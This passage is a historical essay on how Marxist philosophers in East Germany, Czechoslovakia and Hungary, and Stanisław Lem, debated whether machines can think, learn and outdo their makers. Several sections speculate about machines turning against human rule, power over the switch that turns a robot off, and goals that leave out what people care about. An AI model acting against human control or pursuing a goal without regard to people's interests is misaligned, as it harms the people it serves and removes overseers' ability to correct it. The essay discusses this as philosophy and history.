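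Having an inner model does not prove that a machine is conscious. If simple organisms have one, it is not enough for human thought. Klaus described something that thinking probably requires and showed that building it was compatible with Marxism.

### Trial and error, and the uses of chess

Klaus contrasted algorithms, which reach their results by fixed steps, with trial and error, which he thought lay behind the discovery of anything fundamentally new. Trial and error is indirect, and it produces useless, unwanted and unexpected results along with the ones people want.

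This answers the complaint that a machine can only return what its designer put in, as does Glushkov's comparison of programming with teaching. Ashby, whose work East German cyberneticists valued highly, had argued in 1952 that a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer by trial and error. It could choose moves partly at random, keep those that led to wins, and so arrive at a strategy its designer did not know.

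Chess suited Klaus's argument well. He regarded games as models of real or possible situations, in which players practise for conflicts or anticipate them. Some games depend on dice and others have rules that leave no choice, but strategic games such as chess let players choose, and Klaus called them a field for human freedom. A chess program must therefore choose too, and anyone can check how well it does so by counting its wins. Programs now beat the best human players, so a machine can outdo its designer at chess.

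Chess is also an unusually easy case because the rules never change and both players see the whole board, so a machine's inner model can be exact. Klaus himself noted that real conflicts are not fair in the game-theoretic sense, since they favour some players from the start. Success at chess shows that a machine can surpass its designer at a task with clear rules, but it doesn't show how well the machine would cope where nobody knows the rules.

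Klaus also wrote about play with signs, using a distinction he took from the logician Joseph Bocheński. A sign has an eidetic sense if it stands for something, and an operative sense if we know the rules for using it. Mathematicians calculated with the square root of −1 long before they agreed on what it might stand for. They needed only the rule that multiplying it by itself gives −1. Klaus held that a computer can work only with operative signs, because it needs instructions and can do nothing with a theory.

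Klaus did not consider this a defect, because people, too, often think better once they stop asking what each sign means. His model was Hermann Hesse's novel *The Glass Bead Game*, whose players, in Klaus's reading, give the beads meanings at the start and afterwards only follow the rules. He even thought it wise to invent symbol systems that depict nothing, since someone might later use them to describe something real.

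### What Klaus reserved for people

Klaus expected machines to surpass people in one respect. He looked forward to machines that would play with material symbols at a speed and on a scale that people, including the machines' designers, could never match, because nerve impulses travel slowly and human abilities are limited.

His account of learning supports a stronger conclusion, which Glushkov had also reached, that a machine can find facts and methods unknown to its designer. But this ability would not let the machine decide what counts as success. Steinbuch's definition has the system look for the "desired" reaction of the outside world but does not specify who desires it.

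In an article for the party newspaper *Neues Deutschland* on 15 October 1960, Klaus presented cybernetics as a confirmation of dialectical materialism but argued that robots cannot think dialectically. He held that cybernetics could serve philosophy but not replace it.

This limit is hard to reconcile with his later work. Klaus described cybernetics as imitating dialectical contradictions mathematically, and his 1969 dictionary of cybernetics describes such a contradiction as an oscillation that grows until it pushes a system past its limits of stability and destroys the system's old quality. A computer can calculate when that will happen. Klaus could reply that calculating the course of a contradiction is different from thinking one through, but he would then need to explain the difference, as Ilyenkov at least tried to do.

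The limit may also have been partly tactical, since it reassured philosophers that no machine would take over their work and appeared in a newspaper that every party official read. Klaus later described the partnership of people and machines as a kind of joint play. Franz adds that Klaus may also have been thinking of a strategic game between *Homo ludens*, the playing human, and "Robo ludens". Such a game would be worth playing only if the robot could win.

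### Ley's attack and Fuchs-Kittowski's question about meaning

Klaus's most persistent opponent was the philosopher Hermann Ley. In *Dämon Technik?* (Technology a Demon?), published the same year as Klaus's main book, Ley wrote that information technology was Wiener's "fetish" and that Wiener reduced human beings to one special modern problem. Ley thought Wiener had abandoned science for a false utopia.

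Klaus largely accepted that capitalism had influenced cybernetics. He replied that a socialist country should therefore develop its own, and that the science could reach its full potential only there. This was politically clever, but it did not answer the stronger part of Ley's objection, that it is a mistake to describe people wholly in terms of information. That objection, if correct, applies under socialism too.

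Other opponents included the physicist Robert Rompe and the biologist Samuel Rapoport, who spoke against cybernetics in the Academy of Sciences. Little of their criticism was published. Segal explains that few people dared to question cybernetics once the party had approved it, and that Klaus's prestige as a survivor of the camps kept critics out of the journals. The published record from the 1960s therefore makes Klaus's position look more widely accepted than it was.

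Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski (born 1934) wrote a review of *Kybernetik in philosophischer Sicht* in which he accused Georg Klaus of fighting the dogmatists with a dogmatism of his own. The journal for which he wrote it never published it. Fuchs-Kittowski had studied biology and philosophy and took his doctorate under Ley. He was not opposed to computers, and was in charge of installing one at Humboldt University, a ZRA 1 that performed 500 operations a second.

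Fuchs-Kittowski's lasting objection is that processing information is different from meaning something by it. Shannon had deliberately left meaning out of his theory because engineers do not need it to send a message. If a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, it conveys one bit whether it signals that the kettle has boiled or that a war has begun, even though anyone who understood the two messages would treat them differently.

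He found support in Engels for a deeper difference. *On the Categories of Possibility, Limiting Conditions and the Qualitative Development Stages* (Fuchs-Kittowski, 2020) sets out Engels's version of the qualitative leap. If meaning belongs to one of the higher kinds of motion that such leaps produce, nobody can create it merely by processing more binary digits.

More than sixty years after Klaus's book, Fuchs-Kittowski and Stary (2024) returned to the problem in *Wie entsteht Information, wo kommt ihre Bedeutung her?* (How Does Information Arise, and Where Does Its Meaning Come From?), with ChatGPT as their case. They approach it through semiotics, biology and the ways organisations manage knowledge, and open with Kant's remark that we would hardly think much, or correctly, if we did not think in community with others. Fuchs-Kittowski also treats the matter as a moral one in *Against the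 Mind of a Mindless Age, the Power of Computers*, an essay on the responsibility of computer scientists that disputes the assumption that humans can or should be replaced.

Despite their quarrel, Klaus and Fuchs-Kittowski both held that a computer handles signs by rule, without regard to what they stand for. Klaus thought this made the computer a powerful partner in thinking, while Fuchs-Kittowski thought it was why people must remain in charge of what the signs mean.

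Klaus can use the inner model to give a good reply. When the cart overshoots, the signal from its wheels changes what the machine predicts and how it brakes next time. Like the signal in Kolman's automatic pilot, it has its effect without anyone reading it, and it seems to be about the floor. Fuchs-Kittowski could answer that nothing is at stake for the cart. He would be right, but his argument depends on the cart having no needs or interests, so it would not apply to a machine that had them. Neither of them can settle the matter with Shannon's theory, because it omits meaning in people as well as in machines.

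### Ulbricht's support and the party's retreat

The party leader, Walter Ulbricht, wanted to apply cybernetics to the economy. In January 1963 he told the party congress that the field deserved special support, and the same year his government began a reform called the New Economic System, which was meant to let enterprises regulate themselves within a plan. At the next congress, in 1967, he promised that the party would work at cybernetics until it had mastered the science completely. An introduction to cybernetics by Klaus and his pupil Heinz Liebscher went through nine printings of 100,000 copies each.

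Some of the applications were fanciful. In 1965 Klaus and Gerda Schnauss advised the head of a group of factories to use a theorem from telecommunications in deciding how often to check on them. Under the theorem, reconstructing a signal whose highest frequency is *B* requires sampling it at intervals shorter than 1/(2*B*). If a factory's fastest fluctuation repeats every ten days, the director should check more often than every five days. The mathematics is correct, but a director who already knew all of a factory's fluctuations would have little need for the advice, and factories do not fluctuate as regularly as radio waves.

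Other people in the party had reason to feel threatened. *Der Spiegel* reported in 1967 that one group of young technocrats called their economic computer "the functionary guillotine". Klaus described the party as a learning system, which implied that it could be wrong. He distinguished steering, in which orders come from above, from regulation, in which the results influence those who give the orders. He wrote in 1966 that total centralism would be perfect steering and complete democracy would be regulation throughout. He then asked whether a system of total steering could work at all.

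After the Prague Spring of 1968, party officials had less patience with such questions. Dogmatic philosophers attacked Klaus's book on game theory for citing people they considered class enemies, such as John von Neumann. In April 1969 the party's chief ideologist, Kurt Hager, criticised Liebscher by name in *Neues Deutschland*, and the editor who had printed Liebscher's article lost his post.

Erich Honecker replaced Ulbricht in 1971. According to Segal, Honecker announced at that year's congress that cybernetics and systems research had been proved pseudosciences. The evidence is weak, since Segal cites only a milder article by Hager from that November. Hager wrote that cybernetics would remain important, but that the party could not let it replace dialectical materialism or let a specialist's language become the party's own. If that happened, he argued, the party would cease to be Marxist-Leninist.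 Baker writes that officials had begun to see Klaus's "Marxist Cybernetics" as "Cybernetic Marxism".

None of these reasons concerned whether machines can think, so the retreat is not evidence against Klaus's theory of the inner model. The economic failure is more informative, though mainly about planning. Franz argues that an economy cannot regulate itself without a working market, and East German officials went on setting prices by political criteria. Klaus blamed the officials for applying his principles half-heartedly.

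There had been few practical results even in the good years. Klaus-Dieter Wüstneck, who headed the ministry's commission on teaching cybernetics, recalled that the ministry never put the commission's proposals into effect, and that hundreds of young specialists returned from training in the Soviet Union with no prospect of using what they had learned. There was more activity in transport, where Vahrenkamp (2019), in *Mathematik trifft auf Machtkalkül* (Mathematics Meets the Calculus of Power), finds a boom in optimisation during the reform years. Klaus, ill since 1962 and eventually unable to write by hand, dictated his last works from bed.

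## The debate in Czechoslovakia and Hungary

Philosophers in Czechoslovakia and Hungary took up the question largely by assessing Soviet writing on it. Several worked from *Machine and Thought*, by Rovensky, Uyomov and Uyomova. The Czech edition of 1962 included Kolmogorov's lecture as an appendix, and a Hungarian edition followed in 1964. The three Soviet authors answered some objections to thinking machines, but they also held that the brain has infinitely many properties and that a machine could work just as the brain does only if it were made of protein. The first claim drew a reply in Prague and the second in Budapest.

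### What "Can machines ...?" leaves open

In Prague, Tondl argued that questions such as "Can machines think?" and "Can machines create?" are unclear in three ways. "Machines" may mean devices built on known principles or anything engineers will ever build. The standard may be how well people perform the task now or how well anyone might perform it in future. "Think" may refer only to a result, or also to the process that produces it in a person and the material in which that process runs. Two people who agreed on every fact could therefore disagree about whether machines can translate, if one meant producing a rough draft with an existing computer and the other meant understanding the text as a translator does.

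Turing had tried to make the question precise with his imitation game. Tondl valued the game because it set researchers the task of finding algorithms for what we call thinking, but he objected that a machine doesn't necessarily think just because someone is convinced it does. This refutes the view that the questioner's verdict defines thought, though the verdict can still be evidence.

Tondl also objected to dismissing the question. Engineers could dismiss it by listing what current machines could not do, without adding "yet". Wiener dismissed it by calling it a matter of linguistic convention whether a machine that imitates an organism is alive. He cited Humpty Dumpty, who makes words do whatever he likes, and preferred to avoid words such as "life" and "soul". Neither answer satisfied Tondl, who thought that a sufficiently precise question could guide research whatever words people settled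 on.

### Unreliable parts and limited people

Tondl thought that engineers could in principle build a system with about as many parts as the cortex has nerve cells, 10¹⁰. He worried more about reliability, which he defined as the probability that a system will perform a required function for a given time. The more parts a machine has, the sooner one of them fails. If each part works for 100,000 hours on average (more than eleven years), a machine with 10¹⁰ parts will lose about 28 of them every second.

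Tondl took from the American researcher James Culbertson the idea of an "uneconomical robot", which does what an organism does but needs extra elements to make up for losses. He concluded that 10¹⁰ logical elements would hardly be enough to model everything a human brain does. Needing more elements makes the task larger but does not limit what a machine could model.

One can also treat a system as a black box and ask how reliably it handles different situations. The brain's versatility gave it a great advantage over the computers of 1963. But even the best-educated brain fails at some problems, and Tondl saw a deep analogy between a machine's unreliability and human illness. He thought brains and machines differed in degree, and that nobody had identified a level of reliability that machines could not exceed.

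Tondl thought people went wrong when they tacitly compared a limited machine with an unlimited human being, as Rovensky, Uyomov and Uyomova had done by attributing infinitely many properties to the brain. He agreed that no finite list of laws and measurements could describe a brain completely, but said the same was true of every other material system. If we ask only how the brain responds to particular situations, he held, the number of relevant properties is finite. He did not prove this. Still, his opponents needed a difference between brains and machines, and a property shared by all material systems does not provide one.

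Tondl called the belief in unlimited human ability a form of anthropocentrism, as unscientific as geocentrism and similar to belief in an all-powerful being. Borshchev and his colleagues had used the comparison with geocentrism against people who tied thought to earthly life, while Tondl was criticizing people who forgot how little any one person can do. Engels had called human thought sovereign, but only on the assumption that humanity goes on developing without end.

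Tondl also agreed with Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky that thinking machines would grow less like people as they improved, but he gave his own reason. The British neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter had built small wheeled robots that behaved, at a very superficial glance, like tortoises. Tondl argued that giving such a robot more of a tortoise's abilities requires adding parts, which also give it properties that no tortoise has.

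Tondl himself concluded that the greater difficulty lay in understanding people. Engineers know what a computer does, down to elementary operations such as "and" and "not". "Thinking" and "emotion" seem clear only because we know them from the inside, which hides how complicated the processes are. He therefore expected the worst obstacles to come from gaps in psychology, medicine, economics and similar fields. Specialists in each field would first have to find the algorithms of the processes they studied. Doctors, for instance, often relied on imprecise data and unexplained connections, so they had no exact procedure to give a machine.

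### Kalmár's definition

In Hungary, too, some Marxist philosophers had rejected cybernetics in the early 1950s. Sándor Székely (1963), in *A kibernetika néhány filozófiai problémájáról* (On Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics), blamed this on dogmatism and a feeling that comparisons with machines degraded people. He wanted a definition of cybernetics that a Marxist could accept, and thought the best one was in a paper that the mathematician László Kalmár had given at a 1959 conference in Leipzig.

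Kalmár defined cybernetics as the study of the general laws of organisation and information processing in material systems that apply to every form of motion of matter. "Forms of motion" was the Marxist term for what happens at the different levels of matter. In his definition, cybernetics also studies how far lower forms of motion can imitate particular functions of higher ones.

Kolman had appealed to the doctrine of levels to argue that a computer could not think. Kalmár kept the doctrine, but in the second part of his definition he treated the limits of imitation as something for researchers to discover, one function at a time. A philosopher could therefore accept the definition without knowing how wide the limits were, or whether there were any.

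Székely used the first part to define the place of cybernetics among the sciences. Because its laws apply at every level, they are usually more general than those of physics or biology. But they cover only organisation and information, so he thought cybernetics could not take over the work of philosophy, although some enthusiasts had hoped it would.

### Benedikt's limit of 1961

In *A kibernetika néhány filozófiai problémájáról* (1961), which has the same title as Székely's article, Szvetlána Benedikt accepted almost everything the optimists said about particular abilities. She described computers in the United States that learned to run a smelting furnace. Engineers gave the machine a control program with some of the numbers missing. It recorded what happened in the furnace and what the crew did, and after several months it had filled in the numbers and could run the process alone. Lyapunov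 and Sobolev thought that a machine that observed several crews could work out a better method than any of them used. Citing a lecture Wiener gave in Budapest, Benedikt also reported that a program had beaten its maker at draughts.

She concluded that nobody had the right to say that a machine could never perform a specific function of the brain. But she held that one difference would remain whatever engineers achieved, because the world contains infinitely many kinds of thing, each with infinitely many properties, and no programmer can list them all. A machine will therefore respond in a human way only to the part of the world its program covers. Each person also knows only part of the world, but that part has no fixed boundary. She added that even the simplest organisms reflect their surroundings at a higher level than a computer does, because they respond purposefully without a program.

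Her own example counts against this argument. The furnace engineers gave the machine a way to learn the correct responses instead of listing them, and, as Benedikt pointed out, the programmer did not know in advance what program the machine would end up with. Like a child, a machine with a sufficiently general way of learning would not need a list of everything in the world.

Benedikt also answered the British writer P. E. Cleator, whose book *The Robot Era* predicted that learning machines would become conscious and stop tolerating human rule. She argued that a learning machine compares the results of its trials with a task people have set, and that learning can change its methods but not its goal. She concluded that it could turn against humanity only if someone gave it that goal, adding in brackets that the program must contain no errors. This is a large exception, because long programs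 usually contain errors. The argument also doesn't cover a machine whose program is correct but whose task leaves out something people care about.

### Gáspár changes his mind

The sharpest Hungarian criticism of such arguments came fifteen years later, in András Gáspár's *A gépi gondolkodás lehetőségének tagadásával kapcsolatos szemléleti korlátokról* (On the Conceptual Limitations behind the Denial of Machine Thought, 1976). Gáspár admitted that, influenced by what he had read, he had at first set out to prove that machines could not think. He found that the arguments failed, looked for better ones and found none, and only then began to argue the opposite.

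Gáspár mostly criticized Soviet articles from about 1961, which Hungarian readers knew from a collection published in 1963. He acknowledged that some of the writers may have meant only the computers of their day. He chose to read the articles as claims about permanent limits because philosophy teachers were reading them that way and teaching the arguments as proven.

Gáspár's favourite method was to apply an argument to a different subject. S. M. Shalyutin had argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a microscope or a person sees better, since a person simply sees better with a microscope than without one. Similarly, he said, a machine does not have greater mental powers than a person, but people can use it to solve problems they could not otherwise solve. Gáspár "translated" this into the claim that an aeroplane does not fly, that we can say only that a person flies better with one than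 without one, and that even a space probe with nobody aboard does not fly.

The parody shows that a tool can do something itself, but not that a tool can think. Shalyutin was right that a microscope does not see, and Gáspár was right that an aeroplane flies. Since both are tools, calling a computer a tool does not settle which one it resembles, and we have to look at what it does to decide.

Gáspár's other translations work in much the same way. B. S. Ukraintsev had argued that a machine's original program already contains, as abstract possibilities, every program the machine will later develop "independently". Gáspár replied that a newborn baby would then already know, as abstract possibilities, everything it will ever learn. In a footnote he admitted that "is capable of" would be a milder translation than "knows". But the milder claim is true of both babies and machines, so it gives no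 reason to deny that machines can learn. He wrote that a program must exist before it runs, but that it may have arisen inside the machine while other programs were running.

He answered the claim that an artificial brain would need protein by saying that, by the same reasoning, a ship would need living fins and a tractor living legs. He gave a more serious reply to those who examined how a machine stores a concept, found only a code, and concluded that the machine had no concept. He said that researchers might soon find the networks of nerve cells that carry human logic, and that by the same reasoning they would then have proved that people do not think.

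### Three relations and a machine's freedom

The joke about the aeroplane rests on a distinction that Gáspár drew from Kolman's own statement that machines belong to an artificial sphere which people have placed between themselves and nature. Gáspár argued that this implies three relations: between people and the machine, between people and their surroundings, and between the machine and those surroundings. His opponents saw only the first two, in which the machine is always an instrument. Science-fiction writers made the opposite mistake and imagined machines with no human masters.

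A vehicle exploring another planet illustrates the difference. To the engineers who sent it, it is an instrument that extends their reach. But when it meets a crater, it may have to recognise the obstacle and choose a way round it before a signal from Earth can arrive. If any of this counts as machine thought, it belongs to the relation between the vehicle and the ground.

Gáspár used the distinction to challenge the popular question of whether a machine could be cleverer than its maker. He wrote that in relation to people, we can speak only of the cleverness of a means of production, but in relation to its surroundings, of the cleverness of their master. He concluded that we should ask about the machine's freedom instead. He also defined thinking in terms of freedom, as a tool that is necessary but never sufficient for creating, extending and maintaining it. He did not define freedom itself,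 but Marxists commonly followed Engels in taking it to mean control over oneself and one's surroundings, based on knowledge of their laws.

Gáspár's question about a machine's freedom is an improvement on asking about its cleverness. A chess program may outplay every human being and still have no freedom, since it can change only the position on the board. A much less clever machine might have a great deal of freedom if people let it run a factory. Gáspár's question also lets one hold that a machine thinks while denying that it should be free of human control. He expected a thinking robot to be the "subordinate lord" of its natural and technical surroundings.

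But the three relations are hard to separate. A factory robot's surroundings include the people who work there and the switch that turns it off, so freedom towards its surroundings may give it power over people. Gáspár partly saw this. He took from Lem the point that designers want a robot to be both free and restricted, and that these demands often conflict. Lem had criticised the laws that the American writer Isaac Asimov devised to keep fictional robots from harming anyone. He argued that a robot that had to foresee every consequence would be unable to act, that no robot ever has complete information, and that one that learns from experience may learn the wrong things.

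Gáspár answered that all this is equally true of people, who still decide quickly and learn most of the basics from teachers. He said robots could go to school too, in a series of laboratories that would train and test them before they started work. The comparison is partly fair, but schools do not prevent all crime, and teachers start with children whose needs resemble their own. If a generation of robots did become dangerous, Gáspár expected society to stop developing them, though he put a question mark in brackets after that sentence.

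### A plan for a thinking robot

Gáspár did not accept Turing's test. He argued that human thought can appear in infinitely many ways, and no finite number of questions can establish that a machine would match it in all of them. After *n* correct answers, we have no grounds to predict the next one unless we know what inside the machine connects them. He therefore proposed copying the brain's organisation. Researchers would first explain how the brain works, then build computer modules with an analogous structure, and finally educate the robot. He said that AI researchers were taking quite different approaches, and that he did not know whether those could succeed.

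He claimed that anyone who denied that such modules were possible would also have to deny that the brain can be understood, which no materialist could do. This goes too far, since astronomers understand a good deal about how stars work even though nobody can build one.

Rovensky, Uyomov and Uyomova compared a mountaineer walking along the roof of a tall house with a sleepwalker doing the same. Only the mountaineer is aware of what he is doing, and they argued that a machine without awareness would not be thinking. Gáspár accepted that the difference lies in the inner state, but he expected robots to need only those features of consciousness that their tasks require. They would have an inner organisation like a computer's operating system, with a "library" of represented knowledge. He thought this would be so unlike human consciousness that we would have no right to call it consciousness,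 but he still called the robot's activity thinking. His opponents could reasonably ask why he applied the word "thinking" to machines but not "consciousness".

Gáspár saw no use for robots with a full human inner life. He compared a robot that falls in love to an aeroplane designed to mate because birds do. He also did not consider truly thinking robots a problem for the near future. He thought development might stop at any stage for lack of demand, as it had with the steam engine.

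### Benedikt in 1978

Two years later Benedikt replied in the same journal, *Magyar Filozófiai Szemle*, with *A gondolkodási folyamatok gépi modellezésével kapcsolatos filozófiai problémákról* (On Philosophical Problems of the Machine Modelling of Thought Processes). She complained that Gáspár had ignored the extensive foreign literature of the intervening years and had been hard on pioneers when he should have criticized the teachers who still relied on them. She largely agreed with him on the substance.

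Her own position had changed considerably. In 1961 she had cited the doctrine of levels to support a limit on what machines could do. Now she followed the Soviet philosopher L. B. Bazhenov in rejecting that argument, on the grounds that a computer as a whole can have properties that its physical parts lack. She had once ranked the simplest organism above any computer in its ability to reflect the world, but now ranked modern computers above the simpler organisms. She also dismissed the argument from the social character of thought, because researchers can study and describe social influences on a person as they can anything else. In 1978 she considered the belief in fixed limits incompatible with dialectical materialism, which she had earlier thought required such a limit.

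Benedikt split the question about thinking machines into two: how much of thought a machine can reproduce, and whether we should then call what it does "thinking". She considered the first far more important, since its answer matters whatever we decide about the word.

For specific tasks, she relied on a theorem by the Americans Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which states that a network of simplified nerve cells can carry out any behaviour that can be defined completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. She included creative work in this. Glushkov had pointed out that humanity took centuries to find the general solution of the quadratic equation. A program could find it by combining elementary operations into formulas and substituting each formula back into the equation until one worked. Where there are too many combinations to try, as in chess, a program can use rules of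 thumb. If it abandons every line of play that endangers the queen, it saves a lot of time but will never find a queen sacrifice.

General abilities were harder to reproduce. A machine could learn or generalise only in situations that people had defined beforehand, while people can do so in any situation. The Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann had explained why with the example of triangles. One can tell a machine how to recognise a neatly drawn triangle, then one with incomplete sides, and so on, but the list keeps growing and its limits stay vague. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of recognising likenesses in general. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of that general ability might be a wiring diagram of the brain's visual centre. Benedikt inferred that engineers could reproduce general abilities only after someone had formally described the mechanisms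 behind them.

Tondl had made a similar assumption when he asked each science to find its algorithms first. Both were too pessimistic, since today's language models handle a wide range of requests that nobody defined beforehand. They can do this because their builders supplied a method of learning and many examples, much as the furnace engineers in Benedikt's first article had done on a small scale.

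She kept a weaker form of one limit from 1961. She doubted that a machine could ever reproduce all the components of thought together, even if it could reproduce each one. People's motives reflect their needs, which concern an inexhaustible world, so there may be infinitely many motives. Unless a finite set of rules governs how motives arise and change, nobody could describe them all in a finite time.

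She used W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a story that Wiener liked to tell, to show why a missing motive matters. A father wishes on a magic paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. The paw does exactly what he asked but takes no account of what a parent feels for a child. In 1961 Benedikt had thought people were safe as long as a machine pursued the goal they gave it and its program contained no errors, but the paw meets both conditions and still causes harm.

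Benedikt's remaining limit, that a machine cannot exhaustively reproduce human thinking, is real but does not separate machines from people. No person's thinking exhaustively reproduces another's either, and we still accept that both people think. Benedikt herself wondered whether anyone would need a complete copy, since the essentials might be enough.

She agreed with Kolmogorov that the Marxist definition of thought needed changing, but not that any similarity of function was enough to say a machine thinks. She would extend the term "thought" only if the similarity were complete in at least one important respect, or covered the essential properties to a high degree. The machines of 1978 fell well short of that. She also noticed that the existing definition was already too loose to exclude them, since "active reflection of the objective world" describes a computer fairly well if the terms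 are interpreted suitably.

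## Lem on how a machine could become more intelligent than people

Benedikt doubted that anyone would need a complete copy of human thinking. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), best known for the novel *Solaris*, had said much the same fourteen years earlier. In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem (1964) wrote that engineers could most certainly build an electronic brain indistinguishable from a living one, "but no one is going to do it". He compared the project to turning mercury into gold, which physicists had learned to do but had no reason to pursue. Lem wanted machines for work that people could not do at all. He called the technology of building and amplifying intelligence "intellectronics", and his case for it begins with a shortage of scientists.

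### Running out of scientists

Lem reported that the number of scientists was doubling every ten years, but the number of discoveries only every thirty. At those rates, eight times as many scientists would be making twice as many discoveries after thirty years, so each discovery would take four times as many people. The number of scientists cannot keep growing like this, because eventually nobody would be left to recruit.

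Lem thought that if the number of scientists kept doubling every ten years, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. That date is much too early, because five doublings multiply a number by 32, so at least one person in 32 would already have had to be a scientist in 1964. Growth would still have to reach a limit eventually, and Lem's more cautious estimate was that it would level off in thirty to seventy years.

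This worried him because useful technology usually comes from research that had no practical aim, and nobody can tell in advance which research that will be. He compared science to a lottery in which humanity had so far bought every ticket. With too few scientists, it would have to choose which tickets to buy, and he warned that half of them might include no prize. His own figures make this practically impossible, since with a thousand winning tickets in a million, a random half would contain about 500 winners. Losing the other 500 would still be serious, because a civilisation can exhaust one source of energy before it has learned to use the next. Lem argued that if coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, people would hardly have developed nuclear power by the middle of the twentieth.

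Lem borrowed the idea of a communication channel from Shannon and described science as a channel between civilisation and the world. Its capacity depends on the number of scientists, so science runs into an "information barrier" when that number stops growing fast enough. He imagined three outcomes. A civilisation could lose by studying fewer and fewer subjects. It could draw by shutting itself inside an artificial world. Or it could win by finding a way to gain knowledge that does not depend on how many researchers it has. Building large numbers of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number cannot grow without limit either.

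Lem wrote that he was not predicting the fall of civilisation, and that science would continue at the barrier but no longer grow at its old rate. This is milder than the interpretation in a Nautilus essay, that people must become obsolete in one form or another if civilisation is not to decay.

### An amplifier for intelligence

One way to win was Ashby's intelligence amplifier, a device that would increase a person's ability to solve problems as a crane increases a person's strength. Lem observed that people differ about as little in intelligence as in strength. He put the average intelligence quotient at 100 to 110 and the upper limit, which very few people reach, at 180 to 190. He calculated that an amplifier that multiplied intelligence as much as industrial machines multiply muscle power would produce a quotient of 10,000.

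An intelligence quotient doesn't mean much here, because it only ranks people against other people. Lem needed to claim only that human intelligence is far below the highest possible. He thought people were probably "rather ordinary" as intelligent beings go, since natural selection had formed them about a million years ago to meet fairly few requirements.

To build a machine more intelligent than people, engineers have to make something cleverer than themselves. Lem argued that if they write out everything the machine is to do, their program sets the limit of its intelligence. This is too strong, because a program can contain a method of learning, and Glushkov had already shown how even a simple program can find out things its author does not know. But Lem's solution was similar. He proposed that engineers stop trying to work out the machine's inner design in advance.

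Lem's example of such a system was an aquarium of ciliates, single-celled animals. An experimenter adds powdered iron, which the ciliates swallow with their food, and then applies a magnetic field, which affects how they swim. The experimenter now has a controllable system, with the field as input and the swimming as output, made of parts that nobody could draw a plan of. Lem admitted that nobody knew what to do with this system, that similar trials had brought no breakthrough, and that many cyberneticists preferred to stay with electronics.

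He also compared a conventional engineer, who will not jump over a ditch before measuring gravity, muscle strength and the movements of the body, with an unorthodox one who just jumps. The jumper's brain does work that would take a great deal of mathematics to describe, yet the jumper could not write down any of it. Lem wanted the amplifier to solve problems in the same way, without having to put its method into words.

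### Using a machine that nobody understands

Such an amplifier would be a black box, a system whose users know only its inputs and outputs. Lem thought that the division of labour had already partly prepared people to accept this. Nobody understands every device in a modern society, but somebody understands each one. Cybernetics could go further and produce devices that no one understands.

The human brain is the best evidence that black boxes can work, because people think without knowing how they do it. Lem attributed this to natural selection, which had favoured thinking but not an understanding of it. He cited an experiment by the Soviet psychologist Oleg Tikhomirov, who recorded the eye movements of chess players. Just before an idea "suddenly" occurred to the players, their eyes moved very quickly over the board without their being aware of it, so the idea came at the end of an unconscious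 search.

It is much harder to say how engineers would get a black box in the first place. Nature made brains by trial and error. Lem conceded that repeating this with machines would probably take at least hundreds of thousands of years, and that he did not know whether to start from living or lifeless material. He nevertheless declared the problem half solved, since brains prove it has a solution. That is optimistic, because we can know that a solution exists without knowing how much work remains.

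Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, the training of large networks of artificial neurons on examples. Lem's book offers some support for this. He was enthusiastic about the perceptron, an early network with randomly connected parts that learned to recognise letters and digits, and thought its successors might help explain intuition. He also held that a device which works "more or less" well is a better model of the brain than one that reasons by strict logic. But he denied that perceptrons were more accurate models of the brain than ordinary computers, and he suggested living cells and large molecules as the materials for his boldest projects. He did not foresee that digital computers trained on enormous amounts of text would be enough.

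As Lem predicted, the people who build today's language models do not decide what each connection in the network will do, and they can only partly explain the result.

Lem overstated his case when he said that a black box has no algorithm. He reasoned that a brain or a society may behave differently when the same situation occurs twice, but a program that uses random numbers can do this too, and it is still an algorithm. Later in the book he conceded that the answer depends on how strictly one defines "algorithm".

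Gáspár's objection to Turing's test, that a run of correct answers does not guarantee that the next will be correct, also applies here. Testing the box on a wide range of cases reduces the risk, but it does not give the user the kind of understanding that lets an engineer estimate what load would break a bridge.

### Theories too long to read

Ashby's amplifier would choose among far more options than a person can consider. Lem did not think this was enough for science, because a scientist often has to guess that an option exists before anyone can choose it. He therefore imagined a "gnostic machine" that would produce new theories.

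A theory works by leaving out details. A physicist can ignore where an atom has been, because all atoms of the same kind behave alike. People are less interchangeable, and Lem gave the example of a Mr Smith, whose behaviour may change completely after his aunt tells him she is going to disinherit him. A useful theory of society would therefore need a very large number of variables, and the machine might produce it as an enormous system of equations.

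Lem doubted that people could follow such a theory, because it might be too long for anyone to hold in mind. He therefore rejected the hopeful comparison with children, who can understand Euclid's geometry although they could never have invented it. A bacterium divides hundreds of times while a person reads once through its full chemical description. The machine could shorten the theory, but Lem feared that even the short versions would be too hard. He recalled the tale of a king who wanted knowledge. A sage brought him a library on a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, and each time it was too much.

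This is a convincing reason to expect that people will use some theories without understanding them. It does not follow that they could not check them. Someone who cannot follow the calculations behind a weather forecast can still find out whether it rained. Checking is harder when a theory recommends an action whose effects will take decades to appear, and theories of society would often be of that kind. (Lem had a good deal to say about what happens when machines of this sort run an economy.)

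### How evolution gathers information

Machines that look for theories also have a limit. According to Lem, a computer performing a million operations a second can go through all the possibilities for five variables within two hours, but six variables would take thirty thousand such computers several decades. He did not explain these figures, but they roughly fit Kolmogorov's example of the lamp and its switches. At the same speed, one computer could list the rules for five switches in 72 minutes, while thirty thousand would need almost twenty years to list those for six. Like Kolmogorov, Lem concluded that no machine, however large, could succeed by trying every case.

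Lem noticed that living things solve very complicated problems without any such search and without equations. He estimated that if chemists wrote out every reaction by which a fertilised egg becomes an animal, the formulas would not fit on the surface of the Earth, yet the egg develops without them. He wondered whether scientific knowledge could grow in the same way, and called the idea "information farming".

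Lem explained how evolution gathers information by describing a children's game. Each child in the first group receives a packet containing a foil cape and instructions. The child puts on the cape and runs down a dark grey corridor, past an open window where a marksman is shooting peas from a toy gun. A child who gets hit is out. A child who gets through puts the cape back in the packet and hands it to someone in the next group. The capes range from very pale to almost black, and the marksman most easily hits children whose capes stand out against the walls.

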